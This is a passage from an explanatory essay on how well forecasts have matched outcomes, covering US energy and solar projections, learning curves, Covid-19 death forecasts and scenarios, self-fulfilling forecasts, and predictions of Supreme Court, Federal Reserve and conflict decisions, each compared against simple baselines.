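| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |

These were typical. Almost every forecast in a 1970s government review was higher than the outcome. One exception, which was not in the review, was a scenario by Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who supported greater efficiency.

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Working backwards from 201 EJ gives a starting level of about 72 EJ in the early 1970s. A forecast of no change would have been 31 EJ too low, whereas the official forecast was 98 EJ too high. The official forecast's skill against the no-change baseline was about −9.

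For decades, American energy use had risen in step with the economy, and forecasters assumed that this would continue. In 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the US, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Americans responded by using energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with the economy. Statisticians call this a structural break, a change in the relationships that a forecasting model assumes to be constant. Changes in behaviour can also upset population forecasts, but a change in the birth rate at first affects only the youngest part of the population.

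Better price forecasts would not have solved the problem. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual averages for 2000 and still overestimated energy use by 63%. Craig and colleagues describe later work that found models of this type gave the right answer only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models left out most of the improvement in technology. By contrast, a little over half the error in Hansen's climate forecast came from the inputs.

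The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors happened to offset each other. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and missed the slowdown in the 1970s. An evaluator checking it in 1980 would have greatly overrated the method.

Some forecasters predicted the slowdown by examining what people used energy for. By the late 1970s nearly every home in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission reasoned that demand for it could not keep growing as before, and correctly forecast slower growth in electricity use. Craig and colleagues note that this reasoning could still have failed if people had built much larger houses or kept them cooler. They conclude that no method can consistently forecast long-term energy demand accurately, because people keep inventing technologies and reorganising society. Scher and Koomey later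 extended this argument to economic systems in general.

Forecasters' interests may also have influenced their forecasts. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast of fast-growing electricity demand that it had designed to show a need for nuclear power stations. Demand slowed after the oil shocks, the promised fall in the cost of nuclear plants did not happen, and orders for new ones had stopped by the 1980s.

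### The US government's own reviews

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range projections in most years and checks old ones against outcomes. The table gives selected results from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers projections made since 1994 and outcomes up to 2021. For electricity generation, it uses only projections made since 2007.

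| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 98% |

The errors in total energy use are smaller than those of the 1970s, partly because many of the projections looked only a few years ahead. They are still larger than the 4% average error in 20-year population forecasts for countries of comparable size. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* (2014) found that 81% of the projections of total energy use were too high, and the share was the same eight years later.

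According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), American energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while successive projections showed it rising. A forecast of no change would again have done better. The EIA attributes the error to slower economic growth, a shift towards industries that use less energy, and its own rule that the main projection must assume existing laws stay unchanged. New laws have usually made cars, buildings and appliances more efficient, so the rule makes projections of energy use too high. The same rule made projections of wind and solar power too low, because they assumed tax credits would expire on schedule and Congress kept renewing them.

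The rule can't explain everything. Companies learned to extract gas from shale much more cheaply than the EIA expected, and in some years gas production exceeded even the EIA's high-supply projection. Cheap gas then displaced coal. The projection of total energy use was more accurate than the projections of most of its parts, partly because a power station that burns gas instead of coal still supplies the same customers. A projection that overestimates coal therefore usually underestimates another energy source.

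### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly rich member countries, underestimated solar power by much more. In the main scenario of its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, global solar capacity reached 180 GW in 2024. Actual capacity reached that level around the start of 2015 and was more than 2,000 GW by the end of 2024, over ten times the projected figure.

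The IEA started from a higher level in later outlooks but repeated the mistake. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the outlooks against the outcomes and found that the IEA repeatedly projected roughly level yearly installations, while actual installations kept rising. In the 2017 edition, the IEA projected that the world would add an average of about 74 GW a year up to 2040, but the world added nearly 100 GW in 2017 alone.

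The IEA replies that its outlooks are not forecasts. Its main scenario, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, projects what would happen under the policies governments have adopted or announced, and governments went on to adopt stronger ones. This is a fair point about a conditional forecast, since later policies such as the American tax credits can make such a projection look too low. The IEA also publishes five-year forecasts of renewable power. In 2022 it raised its forecast by almost 30% in a single year and attributed this largely to new policies in China, Europe and the US.

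If governments strengthen their policies nearly every year, a scenario that assumes they won't is biased in a predictable direction. An investor who treated it as the most likely outcome would have been wrong every time. Solar panels also became far cheaper than most modellers assumed. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler writes that almost no one foresaw the fall in solar prices since the late 2000s.

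### Learning curves

One simple method would have predicted much more of that fall. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the number built doubled. The same pattern, called a learning curve or Wright's law, fits the cost of many products:

C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)⁻ᵇ

Here Q is the total amount ever produced, C is the cost per unit at that point, and C₀ and Q₀ are the starting values. The exponent b sets the learning rate, which is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling:

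learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

For solar panels the learning rate has been around 20%, which makes b about 0.32. A panel that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after production has doubled once, $64 after a second doubling and $51 after a third. The first doubling may take only a few factories, while later ones require an enormous industry. Solar production has grown so fast that the doublings have continued every two or three years.

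Way and co-authors (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a 23% drop in cost, while the actual rate implies a drop of about 80%. The projections came from large energy models of the kind climate researchers use, some of which limited how cheap solar power could become or how fast it could grow.

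Way and co-authors used learning curves instead, and estimated the size of their forecast errors from the record of more than 50 technologies. They found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the existing energy system, even before counting climate benefits. That result depends on solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and equipment for making hydrogen continuing to get cheaper as they have in the past.

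Other tests partly support the method. Nagy and co-authors (2013) forecast the costs of 62 technologies using only the data available at earlier dates. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules are hard to tell apart when production grows at a steady rate. Meng and co-authors (2021) compared forecasts for several energy technologies with actual costs in 2019 and found that statistical methods of this kind did better than panels of experts. Almost all the forecasts, including the statistical ones, underestimated progress.

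There has been little time to check the 2022 forecasts. Solar panel prices rose in 2021 and 2022 during a shortage of polysilicon, their main raw material, and then fell by almost half in 2023. The fall fits the long-run trend, but much of it came from overproduction in China, and prices below the cost of production are weak evidence about learning. A few years of prices for one technology can't show whether the forecasts for 2050 are sound.

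A learning curve is also a conditional forecast. It gives the cost for a given amount of production, so the forecaster still has to predict production, which depends on cost and on government support. German and Chinese subsidies raised production and so helped make solar panels cheap, which allowed installations to grow with less support. Nuclear power stations in the US, however, became more expensive as companies built more of them, so a forecaster first has to judge which technologies will get cheaper with production, as solar panels did.

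### Inertia in the two totals

World population and American energy use are both totals that depend on human choices, but population has been easier to forecast. The clearest difference is how much of the future total already exists. The National Research Council cites a World Bank projection that about half the people alive in the late 1990s would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the population. Energy use has some inertia too, because people keep cars, boilers and factory machines for years, and the EIA considers this one reason it forecasts consumption better than prices. But most of that equipment lasts for much less time than a person lives, and its owners can use it less as soon as fuel becomes expensive.

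The comparison is imperfect because errors in world population forecasts cancel out between countries, while the energy figures are for one country. But the same difference appears within each subject. China's births have to happen anew each year, and officials forecast them badly while getting the total population nearly right. American nuclear generation comes mostly from plants that run steadily for decades, and the EIA forecast it far better than solar generation, which came mostly from equipment that nobody had yet installed.

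Mistakes also take longer to discover because of inertia. A forecaster can be badly wrong about births and still publish accurate population totals for years. China's planners, for example, would have looked quite successful to anyone who checked only their total for 2020.

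## Covid-19 and forecasts that change what they predict

An epidemic can change course much faster than a population can change size. Infections can double within days and then fall when people stay at home, so a forecast of deaths over several months depends heavily on what governments and the public do.

### Report 9 and its conditions

The best-known forecast of the pandemic came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) estimated that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

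The team simulated people who could infect each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. With no countermeasures, the virus would infect 81% of the population. As a rough check, multiplying Great Britain's 65 million people by 0.81 and 0.009 gives about 470,000 deaths, which is close to the simulation's figure.

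The estimate was a conditional forecast that assumed governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. It also left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of beds. The same paper gave much lower figures under other assumptions.

| Measures in Great Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s, for three to four months | About 250,000 |
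| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing everyone when intensive-care cases rise, over two years | 85,000–98,000 |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities when intensive-care cases rise | 8,700–39,000 |

By December 2022 the UK and the US had each recorded more than 250 excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) per 100,000 people, according to *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*. That is at least 165,000 people in the UK and 830,000 in the US, far fewer than Report 9's estimates of 510,000 and 2.2 million for an unchecked epidemic. The lower toll neither refutes nor confirms those estimates, because both countries took strong measures and later vaccinated most of their people. A proper test would run the model with the measures people actually took, much as climate scientists correct an old temperature forecast for actual emissions.

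A forecast that Ferguson gave nine days later is easier to judge, because the government did roughly what he had assumed. Just after the UK locked down, he told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The restrictions stayed in place through April, but England alone had 45,130 deaths by 1 June.

NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an estimate by Imperial researchers that lockdown had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by 4 May. This is weak support for Report 9, because the estimate comes from another model of an epidemic without lockdown, which nobody observed. It is also hard to know how many people would have stayed at home without an order. When the government relaxed its rules that summer, people in England still had only about half their usual number of contacts.

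The date of the lockdown probably had a large effect on the number of deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a model to estimate that England would have had about 12,000 deaths by 1 June, instead of about 46,000, if the measures had begun a week earlier. If that is roughly right, a forecaster in early March who understood the virus perfectly but misjudged the government's timing by a week could have been wrong about deaths by a factor of almost four.

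### Death forecasts a few weeks ahead

Short-term forecasts have a much better record. From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. Its main results are for forecasts of deaths in the 50 states one to four weeks ahead.

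Each forecast gave a set of ranges, such as one that should contain the outcome half the time and one that should contain it 95% of the time. The researchers scored each range by its width, and added a penalty if the outcome fell outside:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed for, so it is 0.5 for a 50% range. If a forecaster gives a 50% range of 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the width is 20 and the penalty is 4 × 10, for a score of 60. Lower scores are better. For a 95% range with the same limits, the penalty would have been 40 × 10, or 400, because the penalty for a miss rises with the stated confidence. The full measure, the weighted interval score, combines the results for all the ranges with the error of the central estimate.

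The baseline forecast was that deaths would stay at last week's level. A combined forecast, which for most of the period took the median of all the submitted models, had 39% less error than this baseline. Nine models did no better than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times the baseline's error. The combined forecast made the best prediction less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with 31% for one individual model.

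Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were about three to four times as large as at one week. Error also grew for the simple rule used as a baseline, nearly doubling between one and four weeks. More models beat the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11), even though forecasts were less accurate at the longer horizon.

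Deaths are fairly predictable over a week or two because most of the people who will die are already infected. Ferguson and colleagues expected a new restriction to take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, so a decision made today can hardly change next week's deaths. The models' forecasts were least accurate when the trend changed direction. They were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. The organisers had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams made assumptions about those changes instead. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change.

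### Scenarios for the months ahead

A separate project asked modelling teams to project what would happen over longer periods under stated assumptions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses 14 rounds of these projections, made between February 2021 and November 2022. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty with two about another. For example, a round might combine high and low vaccine uptake with a more and a less infectious variant.

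Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the true values fell between the high and low assumptions. They then scored the models on only the scenarios and weeks closest to reality, so that bad assumptions would account for as little of the error as possible.

The true value fell between the high and low assumptions in 14 of the 19 pairs that could be checked. It did so in all eight pairs about biology, including those on how infectious a variant was and how fast immunity faded, but in only six of the 11 about vaccine uptake. In one round, vaccination exceeded the high assumption, and in another, booster uptake fell below the low one.

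These counts make the biology look easier to forecast than it was. In seven of the 14 rounds, new variants that were not in the scenarios disrupted the projections, on average after 22 weeks. The modellers could not predict when the next variant would arrive, though they could describe a known one well enough.

When the assumptions were close to reality, the combined projection had 58% less error for deaths than a forecast of no change. It had about twice the error of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, though those usually used newer data. Its 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths only 78% of the time, so they were too narrow even after the evaluators had excluded the worst assumptions. It did well on the first Omicron wave but badly on the 2021 Delta wave, although the scenarios had covered Delta's infectiousness. It correctly projected an increase in only 24% of the periods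 in which cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising, when health departments most need a warning.

The projections from the most realistic scenarios and weeks were the most accurate in only 57% of comparisons, so less realistic assumptions sometimes produced more accurate projections.

The evaluation leaves out the assumptions that matter most for forecasting governments. The early rounds assumed different levels of distancing and other restrictions, but Howerton and colleagues found no compliance data detailed enough to check those assumptions. They could separate the models' errors from wrong assumptions about vaccination and variants, but not from wrong assumptions about restrictions and compliance.

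### A ranking of preparedness

A few months before the pandemic, another group of experts had tried to measure how well each country could cope with one. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems, and on related matters such as political risk. The US, the UK and the Netherlands came top, according to Sustainable Development Report's *How much do we know about countries preparedness to respond to pandemics?*

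The US scored 83.5 on the GHS Index and then had one of the largest death tolls in the world. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (April 2020) warned that people were misreading the score, because the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. This defence is reasonable, since the index measured capacity and did not estimate how likely any government was to act well. But the team also acknowledged that the index had not predicted a poor response from high-scoring countries like the US. South Korea, ranked ninth, mostly lived up to its rank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*.

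Early studies found that the preparedness scores barely predicted deaths, or predicted them in the wrong direction. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. A useful index should have produced a negative correlation, with fewer deaths in better-prepared countries.

Later studies were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the UK, the correlation fell from 0.52 early in the pandemic to about zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. The virus had reached some well-prepared countries early, and the first few months were a poor guide to later ones.

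Reporting was another problem, because a country with few laboratories may miss most of its Covid deaths and so appear to have done well. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for this and for richer countries having older populations. In the first 300 days, countries with higher scores reported slightly more deaths. After both adjustments, each 10% increase in the score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the margin of error ranged from no effect to 20% fewer. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* also points to under-reporting. Of the index's components, the score for detecting disease was most consistently linked to the gap between excess deaths and official Covid deaths.

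Even the corrected relationship may mostly reflect wealth. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that among 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies had both higher scores, averaging 58 against 47 for emerging economies, and fewer excess deaths. Within each group, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. Someone who knew only which countries were rich could have made much the same prediction. The study also used the 2021 edition of the index, so it is not a clean test of a score published before the pandemic.

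The index could count American laboratories and emergency stockpiles, but it could not measure whether officials would use them well or whether the public would cooperate. The US did receive the lowest possible score for public confidence in the government, which was a relevant warning, but its high marks for capacity outweighed this in the overall score. Even with hindsight, Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, could not fully explain why the US did worse than its peers, partly because nobody had fully audited the government's response.

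### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Report 9 also influenced the response. According to the GLA, London's city government, Imperial's modelling informed the British government's decision to tighten restrictions on 16 March, the day the paper appeared. Nobody can say exactly how much difference the modelling made, because ministers could also see Italy's hospitals filling up.

A reflexive forecast changes the outcome because people learn of it and act on it. The American sociologist Robert Merton described both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. In 1936 he gave Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer as an example of the first kind, because it encouraged workers to form unions, which helped to prevent that outcome. In 1948 he illustrated the second kind with a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their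 money.

Report 9 projected that 510,000 people would die if nobody did anything, and a lockdown does not make that claim false. Many readers took it as an unconditional forecast that 510,000 people would die. People often call the report self-defeating, but that is true only of the unconditional version. Imperial College London (2020) had produced similar figures for government planners on 2 March, and the published version has an added note that they are not "a forecast of what is most likely to happen".

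The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in 1954 that a public forecast can sometimes be accurate even if people change their behavior in response to it. If forecasters know how people will react to each number they might publish, they can look for one that will still be right after the reaction. Dessai and Hulme later raised the problem of self-defeating forecasts in relation to emissions.

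Suppose 100 people will die if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each death in a published forecast makes people careful enough to prevent half a death:

outcome = 100 − 0.5 × published forecast

| Published forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 |
| 75 | 62.5 |
| 66.7 | 66.7 |

A forecaster who ignores the reaction publishes 100 and is wrong by 50. The correct forecast, F, equals the outcome it produces, so F = 100 − 0.5F. This gives 1.5F = 100, or F = 66.7. Mathematicians call this value a fixed point.

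Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a number exists under fairly general conditions. In this example, both the forecast and the outcome must be between 0 and 100, so the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. If the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

There may be more than one such number. In Merton's bank, either a forecast that the bank will survive or a forecast that it will fail could come true. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer one to the other on grounds of accuracy, and whoever publishes the forecast in effect chooses the outcome.

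### What a forecaster would have needed to know in 2020

To use this method, a forecaster must know what would happen without the forecast and how strongly people would react to each possible number. Suppose the forecaster in the example publishes 66.7, but each forecast death prevents 0.8 deaths instead of 0.5. The outcome is then 100 − 0.8 × 66.7, or about 47, which is 20 below the forecast. A forecast of 55.6 would have been correct.

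Nobody had this knowledge in March 2020. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that between 0.4% and 1.4% of infected people would die. They had to assume how many people would comply with each measure, for example that 70% of households would isolate a sick member and 50% would quarantine everyone. They concluded that it "remains unclear" how populations and societies would respond. No country had tried such disruptive measures for so long, so there was no base rate. *Imagining pandemics now, and then* recounts that Ferguson had not thought suppressing a respiratory virus was really an option in the modern world until China did it.

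The reaction must also be smooth, but government decisions are often abrupt. Suppose 40,000 people will die with a lockdown and 500,000 without one, and the government will order a lockdown only if the published forecast is at least 100,000 deaths. Any forecast below 100,000 then leads to 500,000 deaths, and any other forecast leads to 40,000. So no single published forecast can be correct, even if the forecaster knows the government's rule exactly.

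The forecaster could still publish both figures, each with its condition, and both could be correct whatever the government did. Report 9 took this approach, and the American hubs later divided the work similarly, with one collecting forecasts and the other scenarios. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a recent guide for American health departments, also separates forecasts from scenarios. But a hospital manager who has to order beds for next month needs to know which condition will hold.

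Reflexivity matters much less for forecasts of deaths a week ahead, because people have little time to change the outcome. If publishing the forecast prevented only 0.02 deaths for each death it predicted, a forecaster who ignored this effect and predicted 100 deaths would see 98.

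## Forecasting the decisions of courts, central banks and parties to a conflict

Courts and central banks decide the same kind of question repeatedly, often on announced dates and from a short list of options. Forecasters can therefore consult a record of past decisions, which they almost entirely lacked for lockdowns in March 2020. Researchers have compared the accuracy of forecasts of court and central bank decisions, and of how strikes, takeovers and border disputes ended, with chance or a simple rule.

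### The US Supreme Court

*Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared the forecasts of a statistical model with those of legal specialists for every case the US Supreme Court heard in its 2002 term. Both predicted, before oral argument, whether the justices would affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling.

The model used six general features of each case, such as the area of law, the type of party appealing and which appeals court the case came from. It did not use the details of the law or the facts. The researchers built a decision tree for each justice from 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. In the tree for Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often settled close cases, the first branch was whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal direction. If it had, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse. The specialists, mostly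 law professors, could use anything they knew.

The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the specialists 59%. But the Court usually reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, since it has little reason to take up a decision it agrees with. Predicting "reverse" every time would probably have beaten the specialists. It is less clear that the model beat this rule, because the term had only 68 cases and the margin of error on the 75% is therefore about 10 percentage points either way.

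The specialists predicted individual justices' votes slightly better than the model did, getting 68% right against its 67%. Martin, Quinn and Ruger (2004) explain in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* that the model did better on the five most conservative justices, including O'Connor. A forecaster can misjudge several votes in a 9–0 case and still get the outcome right, but a single mistake about the deciding vote in a 5–4 case is enough to get it wrong.

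One term with the same justices is a narrow test. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) tested a model on two centuries of Supreme Court decisions, from 1816 to 2015, with about 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 votes. The model combined many decision trees and used only information available before each decision. It predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes correctly. Over the last hundred years of the record, it beat a simple rule based on the Court's recent reversal rate by almost 5 percentage points, even though Katz and his colleagues had chosen the best version of that rule with hindsight.

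So most of the model's accuracy comes from the base rate, and the details of the case add a little. Human forecasts can improve accuracy more if enough people take part. The same researchers later studied a public game in which players predicted the Court's decisions. The best ways of combining the players' forecasts were right about 80% of the time.

These scores cover only whether the Court affirmed or reversed. A company with a case before the Court may care more about whether the ruling changes the law for everyone or settles a narrow point of procedure, and none of these models predicted that.

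### Interest rates at the next meeting and a year ahead

The US Federal Reserve sets its main interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year, nearly always in steps of a quarter of a percentage point. Traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the rate, so anyone can work out roughly what they expect:

probability of a cut = (current rate − expected rate after the meeting) ÷ size of the cut

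Suppose a central bank's rate is 4.00%, interest-rate contracts imply a rate of 3.80% after the next meeting, and the only plausible change is a cut of 0.25 percentage points. The implied probability of a cut is then 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. This is approximate because the contracts' prices also include some compensation for risk.

In 2022 the Fed raised its rate at seven meetings in a row, by a total of 4.25 points. Each time, it chose the increase that traders had thought most likely the day before. Traders came closest to being wrong in June. Fed chair Jerome Powell had said in May that the committee was not actively considering an increase of 0.75 points, and a week before the June meeting traders still expected 0.5. They switched to 0.75 two days before the decision, after a bad inflation report and a newspaper story suggesting that officials had changed their minds.

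The Fed's decisions were far harder to predict a full year ahead. Each December, its officials publish forecasts of where they will have set the interest rate a year later. The table gives the median forecast and its skill relative to a forecast of no change.

| Year | Rate at start | Officials' forecast for year-end | Actual rate at year-end | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 0.34 |
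| 2023 | 4.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 0.91 |
| 2024 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 0.96 |
| 2025 | 4.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 0.86 |

Traders predicted the Fed's decisions no better than its officials did. At the end of 2021 they expected about three increases of a quarter point in 2022, much like the officials, and the Fed made the equivalent of seventeen. For 2024 they expected about six quarter-point cuts, and the Fed made the equivalent of four. For 2025 they expected one or two cuts, and the Fed made three.

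The 2022 forecast failed mainly because the officials misjudged inflation. In December 2021 they expected prices to rise by 2.6% over the following year, but prices rose by nearly 6%. Under a rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, a central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. By that rule, an inflation forecast that was 3 points too low would make the interest-rate forecast about 4.5 points too low. The actual miss was 3.5 points, so someone who had known the inflation figure and applied the rule would have been off by about a point. In this case the aggregate quantity was harder to forecast than the institution's response, which was more or less what its published goals implied.

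Central banks also make themselves easier to predict. Officials hint at their decisions in speeches because surprises can disrupt markets, and a committee that knows what traders expect has some reason to deliver it, which makes the forecast slightly self-fulfilling. Forecasts fail when the hints are misleading. In November 2021 the Bank of England left its rate at 0.1% when traders had expected an increase, then raised it in December when most economists expected it to wait. Hints about the distant future are much less reliable. The Reserve Bank of Australia said during 2021 that it did not expect to raise its rate until 2024, but raised it in May 2022.

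### Strikes, takeovers and a dispute over a river

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested how well people could predict the outcome of a conflict between a few parties with much at stake. A manager at Contact Energy, an electricity company, had told him that its executives had acted out the roles of their competitors before a new market opened. The executives ignored the result because it was so different from what they believed, but the manager said it turned out to be right, "to our cost".

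Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave people a short disguised description of a real conflict and asked them to pick, from a list, the decision the parties had made. Some were students using their own judgement, and others were game theorists, who study mathematically how people should act when the result depends on what others do. Other students each took a role, met, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green called this method simulated interaction and counted the group's decision as its forecast. Accuracy was the share of forecasts that matched the real decision.

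*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) brought the number of conflicts studied to eight. In the table, "chance" means picking an option at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
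| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel plant investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did no better than the students. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less, and those who spent longer on a problem did no better. Before seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had guessed that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and simulated interaction 40%.

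Experts on conflict did little better. Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong reported in 2007 that specialists using their own judgement were right 32% of the time on the same kind of problem, though they were confident in their answers. Specialists who had to list similar past conflicts and base their forecasts on how those had ended were right about 45% of the time. In 2011 Green and Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out, and their forecasts were still right about a third of the time. People seem to need to act out the offers and refusals to forecast well, perhaps because there are too many moves to work through in their heads.

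The 105 simulations cover only eight conflicts. Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. That is decent evidence that it was better on conflicts like these. But eight conflicts are too few to establish that its true accuracy is near 62%, because its accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% across them and a different eight could give quite a different average.

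The choice of conflicts affected the game theorists' result. The 2002 study had included a drug company deciding whether to keep selling a dangerous product, and 84% of the game theorists predicted its decision correctly. Green left this case out of the later comparison because the company's customers were not there to negotiate. Including it raises the game theorists' average to 37%, above the students' 31% but still far below the 63% for simulated interaction.

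Green added three conflicts of the types game theorists seemed to prefer, because other researchers had suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. The game theorists did better on those, with 39% right. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory, so role-playing's advantage was probably larger than it looked. Armstrong had supplied much of the data and was Green's co-author, so independent replications would carry more weight.

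A more serious problem is that the people who wrote the descriptions usually knew how the conflict had ended. They may have included the details that turned out to matter and left out distractions, and they also supplied the list of options. Every method used the same material, so this doesn't explain why simulated interaction was the most accurate. But a manager facing a live dispute, with no list of options and too much information, should probably expect accuracy below 62%. The method is also labor-intensive, since each forecast took about six people.

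### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made much stronger claims for game theory. His original model needs three numbers for each party to a negotiation: its position on a scale, its potential influence, and how much priority it gives the issue. An expert on the subject usually supplies them. A computer then estimates, for every pair of parties, whether one would gain by challenging the other and whether the other would give in.

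Bueno de Mesquita (2011) reports in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that this model was right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases, according to evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. Feder has said in an interview on the Hoover Institution's website that the agency made the forecasts before the events happened. Feder's evaluations are the main outside check on the model's record in government, but Bueno de Mesquita writes that the meaning of the 90% "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments do not explain how accuracy was measured.

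Green pointed out that the government experts who supplied the numbers were also right about 90% of the time in Feder's 1995 evaluation. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more demanding measure, on which the model was exactly right about 60% of the time and the experts half as often. When the two disagreed, the model was right. If Feder's scoring was sound, the model turned what the experts knew into more precise forecasts than they could make on their own. Nobody has published a baseline for these cases, such as how often the existing policy continued.

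The European Union gave researchers a more open test, because they could run several models on the same legislative decisions. Christopher Achen found that a weighted average did as well as or better than any of the complicated ones:

forecast = sum of (position × influence × priority) ÷ sum of (influence × priority)

Suppose three governments want a new emissions limit set at 0, 50 and 100 on a scale of strictness. Their influence is 10, 10 and 5, and the priority they give the issue is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying influence by priority gives weights of 8, 4 and 4. The forecast is the weighted average of their positions, (0 + 200 + 400) ÷ 16, or 37.5. This calculation uses no game theory. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* has since confirmed the accuracy of this kind of compromise model for reforms between 1997 and 2013.

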